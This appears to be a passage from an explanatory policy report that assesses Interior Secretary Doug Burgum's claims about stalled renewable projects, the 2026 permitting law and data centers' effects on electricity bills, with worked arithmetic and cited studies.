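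If we assume capacity factors of 25% for solar, 35% for onshore wind and 45% for offshore wind, Heinrich's 119 GW of wind and solar would produce about 36 GW on average. The Berkeley laboratory's central forecast implies that new data centers will draw about 42 GW on average by 2030. If all the stalled projects were built, they could generate more than four-fifths of the electricity that the new data centers will use, though not always when the centers need it. The actual loss is smaller, because developers abandon many projects even when permits come quickly.

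The $11.6 billion is fairly small when spread over the roughly 4.4 trillion kilowatt-hours the US generates in a year, at about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

Heinrich's delayed projects matter more to Burgum's argument than the nine cancelled wind farms in Patteson's count. A solar farm that is waiting for one signature could be running within a year or two. The nine wind farms existed only as plans, and few if any would have produced power before the 2030s, when the period that Burgum considers decisive will be over.

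A long enough delay can also end a project. Developers who started construction by July 4, 2026, have four years to finish and still claim federal tax credits. According to S&P Global's *Permitting obstacles impede renewables rush ahead of US tax credit deadlines* (2026), projects that missed that date and had not qualified under earlier rules must come online in 2027 to claim the credits. The article cites state and local permits as obstacles as well as federal ones, so Interior is not responsible for every project that runs out of time.

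### What one wind farm adds

An 800-megawatt offshore wind farm with a capacity factor of 45% produces an average of 360 megawatts (800 × 0.45). Over a year, it generates about 3.2 million megawatt-hours, enough to run roughly 257,000 AI chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.

The farm's output on the day the grid is closest to running out of power might be far from that average. It might produce 700 megawatts in a winter storm and 40 on a still August evening. Grid operators therefore credit each plant with the output they can expect from it in the riskiest hours. This farm would count as 240 megawatts if they expect 30% of full power, or 480 if they expect 60%. Offshore winds in the Northeast are usually strongest in winter, so the farm helps a grid more if its shortages come on cold nights rather than hot evenings.

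Storage can shift some of the wind farm's output to the hours when it is most needed. A 200-megawatt battery that lasts four hours holds 800 megawatt-hours, enough to carry power from a windy afternoon into the evening peak. It can't cover a long calm, because replacing the farm's average output for three windless days would take almost 26,000 megawatt-hours, or more than 32 such batteries. The grid needs other plants for that, and today those are mostly gas.

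A gas plant of about 425 megawatts, running at an 85% capacity factor, would generate as much electricity in a year as the wind farm and would usually be available when demand peaks. Megawatt for megawatt, Burgum is right to prefer gas. But Schonhardt and Hiar reported in September 2025 that orders for gas turbines already faced a years-long backlog. Companies that ordered early will get their turbines, and gas will supply much of the new demand. A company that orders now will have to wait, and cancelling a wind farm doesn't shorten the wait and may lengthen it, if those who were counting on the wind power order gas turbines too.

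The argument from speed is also weaker for new offshore wind farms, which take many years to get from lease to operation. The argument applies best to offshore farms already under construction, and to solar farms, onshore wind and batteries.

### Burgum's replies

Burgum told the Senate energy committee in April 2026 that "we have no ability to dispatch wind and solar", according to T&D World's *Senate Democrats, DOI's Burgum Trade Blows Over Renewable Energy*. He also denied that more of either would make energy more affordable. Lack of dispatchability is a good reason to build gas plants and batteries alongside wind and solar, and to keep old plants open until replacements are ready. Senator Angus King of Maine, who was arguing with Burgum, agreed that baseload plants should not close early. But intermittent output is a poor reason to stop a private company from building a wind farm that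 would save fuel whenever the wind blows. Burgum's argument is also hard to reconcile with a policy that holds up storage, which accounts for 43 GW of the stalled projects on Heinrich's list. Burgum himself had told the Senate in January 2025 that renewables with storage were "certainly the future".

His department's national security argument starts from a real problem, since spinning blades can clutter radar. The Pentagon has long reviewed wind projects for this reason, and some may need changes. But security concerns alone are hard to reconcile with the timing of recent approvals. In November 2026, a Pentagon official acknowledged in a court filing that 400 wind projects were stuck in review. The Pentagon cleared 41 of them after the Senate passed a permitting bill that Democrats had helped to write. Jason Grumet, head of the American Clean Power Association, a renewable energy lobby,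 told Kimball that the approvals were part of the negotiations (*Trump administration signals it will stop blocking renewable energy*, 2026). According to Plumer and Halper, the 41 projects had already completed their reviews and lacked only a final signature.

Burgum justified the Empire Wind order by saying the Biden administration had rushed the project's approval. But Equinor had held the lease since 2017 and did not get approval for its construction plan until early 2024. A long process can still miss something, but Interior let work resume after a month under the same permits. The claim of a rushed approval also doesn't explain the July 2025 rules, which slowed decisions that Burgum's own department was making.

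Burgum has a better argument when he says that the last administration favored renewables. When Heinrich accused Interior of putting a thumb on the scale, Burgum answered that "we just came out of four years of that", and King conceded that Burgum had a point. Heatmap News' *What a President Can and Can't Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026) notes that Democratic presidents have also used their powers to stop mines, pipelines and drilling. But a past bias toward renewables is a reason to treat energy sources evenly now, and reversing the bias doesn't help a country that is short of power.

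Burgum also told the senators that it was "absurd" for a court to say "that we can't review projects". That misdescribes the April injunction, which removed the extra layers of approval and let ordinary environmental consultations resume. Heinrich replied that six projects had completed the entire review and lacked only Burgum's signature.

North Dakota is the country's third-largest oil-producing state and gets about 40% of its electricity from wind and other renewables. Bartnick argued that the US would do better in the AI race if the administration copied the policies Burgum followed there as governor.

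### What the new permitting law changes

Burgum also wanted faster permits for all kinds of infrastructure, and the blockade held up talks on them. Heinrich and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the lead Democratic negotiators, paused the talks in December 2025, when Interior halted the five offshore projects, because the administration was obstructing offshore wind, according to IFP's *how to create real permitting certainty*. King told Burgum in April that "the most significant obstacle to getting that done is you."

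The talks later resumed, and Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act at Interior's headquarters on December 3, 2026. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the law limits environmental reviews and lawsuits over permits, and expands federal power to approve large transmission lines. The law also sharply restricts the government's ability to revoke permits it has already issued. This protection covers pipelines as well as wind farms, so it would also bind a future Democratic president.

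For stalled projects, the most important change is the right to sue over unreasonable delay or systematic discrimination. A developer that wins could collect 50% to 100% of the project's expected construction cost. Developers will have to wait six to nine months before filing, so the first suits could come in the summer of 2027. By then, a project that missed the 2026 construction deadline will have only months left to come online in time to claim its tax credit.

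Until the lawsuits begin, much depends on what the administration does. Jarrod Agen, executive director of the council that Burgum chairs, promised on December 2 that "we will follow the law." Trump had said in November that he would not approve wind turbines because they are "a major loser". *What the permitting reform bill could do for renewable energy* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, expects the administration to find other ways to limit clean energy. An early test will be the administration's handling of about 50 wind projects before the Pentagon, which industry groups say raise no security concerns.

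The Solar Energy Industries Association, a trade group, projected that the law would add about 167 GW of solar between 2028 and 2035, along with more wind and less new gas. Fischer (2026), in *BAAJA Permit Reform*, points out that the figure is the difference between two modeled scenarios, so it depends on how much delay the group assumed without the law. Nearly all of that capacity would come online after Trump leaves office in January 2029.

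The law should make it very hard to interfere again with the five large wind farms now operating or under construction in the Atlantic. It does little for the offshore projects whose developers have already sold back their leases. Grumet expects investors to take some time to regain confidence in offshore wind, and few companies are likely to start a new project while Trump is president.

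## What data centers do to household electricity bills

Burgum argues that data centers can lower other people's electricity bills. Most of a grid's costs are fixed, because a utility has to pay for its plants, poles and wires however much electricity flows through them, so a large new customer reduces everyone else's share. This is probably his strongest argument, but many Americans believe data centers raise bills. The share of people in Heatmap Pro polls who blamed data centers for higher prices rose from 28% to 53% between summer 2025 and early summer 2026, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates*, which argues that this view is mistaken.

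Burgum has denied that AI raises electricity rates, including in a television interview that Fox News titled *Secretary Burgum denies data centers are increasing electricity costs*. One news report from May 2026 presented him as conceding the point, but a fuller quotation from the same event shows that he was stating the objection in order to reject it.

### When a new customer lowers rates

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so it needs to collect 10 cents for each one. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility can serve it with its existing equipment, the same $100 million is spread over 1.25 billion kilowatt-hours and the price falls to 8 cents. But if the utility has to spend $40 million more a year on new plants and lines, the price rises to 11.2 cents.

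Rates stay the same if serving the new customer costs $25 million a year, or 10 cents for each extra kilowatt-hour. A new customer lowers rates only if serving it costs less per kilowatt-hour than the utility's current average.

Burgum's argument therefore works best on a grid with spare capacity, but he also says the country is desperately short of power. In a shortage, new customers need new plants. Josh Kramer, who helps run North Dakota's association of rural electric cooperatives, said that generation used to cost about $800 a kilowatt and now costs $2,700 (North Dakota News Cooperative's *North Dakota’s delicate electricity price balance faces challenges*).

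### Burgum's North Dakota example

Burgum cites a $1.2 billion data center in a North Dakota town of 800 people, where he says electricity rates fell. He did not name the town. Harwood, near Fargo, has about 800 people, but KFGO reported that the developer Applied Digital planned to open its data center there in the second half of 2026, too late to be the one he described. He more likely meant Ellendale, a town of about 1,100 where the same company opened its first data center in 2023. That campus has since grown into a $5 billion project.

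If Burgum meant Ellendale, the records support him. In November 2023, Montana-Dakota Utilities (MDU), which serves the site, cut monthly bills by $5.09 for households using 800 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Prairie Public's *MDU electric customers will see a reduced bill, starting Nov. 1* (2023) attributed the cut to the data center. MDU says it credited $38.4 million to its North Dakota customers over three years because of Ellendale. Huber and Haiar reported that the average customer saved about $70 in 2025.

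Adding a large customer in Ellendale cost little. Applied Digital chose the town for its data center because a nearby substation collects power from several wind farms, and some of that power could not reach other customers. The company buys its own energy on the wholesale market and helps pay for existing transmission lines. So Burgum's best evidence that data centers lower bills depends partly on wind power.

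The effect on household bills also depends on the regulator. MDU proposed keeping all of the transaction charge it adds to Applied Digital's bill, but the North Dakota Public Service Commission's *Electric Service Agreement-Applied Digital Approval* (2024) requires MDU to return 70% of it to customers. The order also bars MDU from charging customers for removing the site's equipment if Applied Digital leaves.

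MDU customers' bills are now rising anyway. In September 2026 the typical household began paying about $12.90 more a month, or $155 a year, while the commission considers a permanent increase (North Dakota Monitor's *North Dakota regulators approve short-term electric rate increase for MDU* (2026)). MDU says the increase is due to labor and equipment costs, not data centers. If so, households would be paying more without the Ellendale campus, but the savings from it cover less than half of the increase. MDU forecast that those savings could reach about $250 a year once the campus is complete, according to minutes from the North Dakota Legislature.

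The Atlas Power Data Center near Williston had the opposite effect on the same utility. Burgum announced the project as governor and praised the state's "incredibly reliable, affordable and redundant power supply", according to the North Dakota Governor's Office. The data center then added 200 megawatts of demand to an area whose transmission lines were already strained. When a line is full, the grid operator has to run more expensive plants closer to the customers, who pay the difference.

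MDU told the state commission that this congestion cost it about $21 million in 2023. That is more than half of what it credited to customers over three years because of Ellendale. Atlas buys its power from another supplier, so its payments did not offset MDU's costs. MDU blames Atlas for the congestion but also accuses two regional grid operators of charging MDU twice. Federal regulators rejected MDU's complaint, and MDU appealed. In *Deferred Accounting- Congestion Litigation Application* (2025), the North Dakota Public Service Commission let MDU recover up to $1.05 million in legal costs from customers, reasoning that customers would get the money if MDU won.

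Randy Christmann, who chairs the commission, said of data centers, "I have seen them have very adverse impacts and very positive impacts." He had warned in 2023 that the Ellendale savings could disappear because the company could move out as quickly as it had moved in.

### Studies of retail prices

The national evidence up to 2024 favors Burgum. A 2025 study by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise more slowly in states where demand grew more (cited in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?*). But cheap power may attract data centers, rather than data centers keeping prices down. Burgum himself told a gas industry conference in December 2025 that no one would put data centers in places with high electric rates (Anchondo 2025, *Burgum calls California,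 New England a ‘national security risk’*).

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices. They used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects prices only by influencing where companies build data centers. They estimated that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowers residential prices by about 0.4%, and that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's rates by about 6%.

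Their study, written for EPRI, ends just before the largest part of the boom. At the end of 2024, the grid still had excess capacity and cheap gas was holding down generation costs, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?*. The researchers caution that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

A study of Texas suggests that data centers could raise household electricity bills by 2030. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) modeled 371 announced projects with a combined demand of 38.9 GW. In one representative case, the projects raised residential costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges caused the rest.

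The two studies are compatible because one measures what happened on a grid with spare capacity and the other models the effect of a huge amount of new demand. The Texas figure is a high estimate if, as seems likely, developers never build many of the announced projects. But the Texas study identifies a problem that the fixed-cost argument leaves out. Even if a data center pays for every wire it needs, it can raise the market price of electricity for everyone else.

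### How capacity auctions raise bills

In the PJM region, data centers can raise bills before they open. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak for a future year, adds a safety margin and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity. Every plant whose offer is accepted gets the price of the most expensive accepted offer. Utilities pay for their share of the capacity and pass the cost on to customers.

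Suppose existing customers need 100 GW, and PJM can buy it for $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 billion in total. Then PJM forecasts that data centers will need another 5 GW, and it has to accept offers of $80,000 per megawatt to get it. The data centers pay $400 million for their own capacity. Everyone else pays $8 billion for the same 100 GW, which is $3 billion more than before.

Data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or nearly 40%, of capacity charges in PJM's latest auction, according to Bogage, Renshaw and McLaughlin (2026) in *Trump pledge on data center power supplies draws skepticism*. They did not name a source for the figure. Spread evenly over the 67 million people PJM serves, $6.3 billion would be about $94 each, though businesses and the data centers themselves pay part of it.

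Data centers are only one reason for high capacity prices. The consulting firm E3 attributed about half of an earlier jump in PJM's prices, between the auctions for 2024/2025 and 2025/2026, to growing demand. The rest came from plant retirements, changes to the auction's design, lower reliability ratings for fossil fuel plants and other limits on supply. In a separate study for Virginia's legislature, E3 found no evidence that data centers had shifted their costs onto households in the past. Household bills can rise even without such a shift, because a fair share of the cost is larger when the cost goes up for everyone.

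If the forecast demand never comes, PJM's customers still pay for most of the capacity it bought. New plants carry a larger risk because a utility may spend decades recovering their cost. In the earlier example, if the utility spends the extra $40 million a year and the data center never opens, its existing customers pay 14 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10. Since developers often ask several utilities to serve the same project, some of this spending could easily be for data centers that are built elsewhere.

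### Renewable targets and closed power plants

Burgum blames high prices on state energy policy instead. At an April 2026 Senate hearing covered by T&D World, he said that "every state that has a renewable target" has electricity prices about 50% above average. New Mexico is a counterexample. Its law requires utilities to get half their power from renewables by 2030, yet it has the second-cheapest electricity in the country, according to KSJB. North Dakota, which has the cheapest, gets 35% of its power from wind.

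The claim is also arithmetically implausible. States with renewable targets use about half of the country's electricity. If they all paid 50% more than a national average of about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, the other states would have to average about 6.5 cents, which is less than even North Dakotans paid in 2024 (7.93 cents).

A weaker version of the claim may be true. Several states with ambitious renewable targets have very high electricity prices. California's residential prices are 96.7% above the national average, according to the Center for Jobs and the Economy's *Do Data Centers Drive Higher Electricity Prices?* (2026). But California also pays heavily for wildfire damage and prevention, so the comparison doesn't show how much its renewable target adds.

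Burgum's other explanation is that states forced baseload plants to close too early. E3's analysis gives him some support, since retirements did contribute to PJM's higher capacity prices. Christmann also attributes rising costs in North Dakota to coal plant closures around the country and transmission lines for remote renewable projects.

But plants also close because they are expensive to run. Travis Jacobson, an MDU vice president, told North Dakota lawmakers that the company shut two aging coal plants because they were no longer economical, and that buying a wind farm made more sense (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota utility regulators take up MDU rate increase, data center cases*). Keeping such plants open might have made capacity auctions cheaper, but customers would have had to pay for the plants another way.

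### Making data centers pay

Burgum supports a "bring your own power" rule, under which data center companies supply or pay for the electricity they need. If the data center in the earlier example paid the whole $40 million for new equipment and another $5 million toward existing costs, everyone else's price would fall from 10 cents to 9.5 cents. Households can therefore pay less even when a data center is expensive to serve, if its contract requires it to pay more than the costs it adds.

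The rule can't remove every effect on the wider market. In the Texas study, allowing new gas plants near data centers reduced the increase in residential costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

In January 2026, Burgum announced an agreement with a bipartisan group of governors to bring more than $15 billion of new power plants to PJM. In the Interior Department's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026), he promised that technology companies would fund the plants "without charging its citizens a cent". The announcement did not name the companies or the plants, and a search found no later news of a plant funded under the agreement. At Kramer's price of $2,700 a kilowatt, $15 billion would buy about 5.6 GW. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by about 60 GW between 2027 and 2036, so the agreement would cover less than a tenth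 of that growth even if the companies built every plant.

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is broader but weaker. The White House introduced it in March 2026 and announced in July that more than 200 governors, utilities, data center developers and others had signed. Trump said the largest tech companies had "formally committed" to fund or build all the energy infrastructure they need. But the pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism (Worland, 2026, *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI*). Jesse Lee of Climate Power called it a "pinky promise". MDU has signed, but its customers already had firmer protection from the state commission's orders.

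Congress has since passed a law, which is much stronger than a pledge. The permitting bill that Trump signed in December 2026 would force AI companies to pay their grid costs, according to *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026), which was written before the bill passed. But if "grid costs" means wires and substations, the requirement covers only the smaller part of the increase in the Texas study. Some opponents also feared that the bill would speed up the data center boom, which could push wholesale prices higher.

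Experts disagree about how much needs to change. Worland describes a July 2026 panel at which Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, argued that states and utilities should quickly adopt a range of regulatory fixes to shield customers from data center costs. Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist, wanted to redesign electricity rates altogether and give federal regulators more power to build transmission. His approach could reduce costs that no contract with a data center would affect, but it would take years and require Congress to act again.

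PJM has also capped its auction prices. The cap helps households immediately, but critics warn that it could discourage companies from building the plants that would bring prices down.

### Accusations about money

Burgum told Breitbart that opposition to data centers is "not organic and local" and that "foreign source dark money" powers it. Dark money is political spending by groups that don't disclose their donors. The Center for Western Priorities replied in *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026) that he treats local communities "as an obstacle to override".

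The evidence for his claim is weak. Power the Future, a pro-fossil-fuel group, wrote to lawmakers about the funding of environmental organizations that oppose data centers. Fox News reported that three nonprofits had received over $13 million from pro-environmental donors, but that it was unclear whether the donors meant the money for fighting data centers. Some investors accuse China of organizing the opposition. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* calls the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign "thin".

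National groups may well help local campaigns against data centers, but that doesn't make residents' concerns about noise, water or bills insincere. Dark money also supports data centers. Build American AI, which is backed by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says it has $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers (Sludge, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, 2026).

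Burgum also faces questions about his own investments in AI. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*, a ProPublica investigation published on November 6, reported that he has between $18.1 million and $64.4 million invested in AI companies through Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. The range is wide because federal disclosure forms don't require exact values. Save Our Parks, a public-lands advocacy group, classified holdings as AI companies based on their marketing materials. This method probably overstates his stake in AI, since many ordinary software companies now advertise AI features, and it doesn't show how much any of them would gain from new data centers.

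The Interior Department replied that Burgum has complied with federal ethics and disclosure rules and called the idea that his investments drive his decisions "false and completely unsupported", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Burgum AI Investments and Data Centers on Public Land* (2026). The ethics agreement he signed for his confirmation let him keep his stake in Arthur Ventures, though he promised to step down from his roles there. He was promoting data centers long before he joined the cabinet, but he already had AI-related investments as governor.

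Ethics experts told ProPublica that the investments appear acceptable under the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which sets a high burden of proof. Separate rules call for officials to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Richard Painter, who was President George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, said the Bush administration would have told Burgum to recuse himself.
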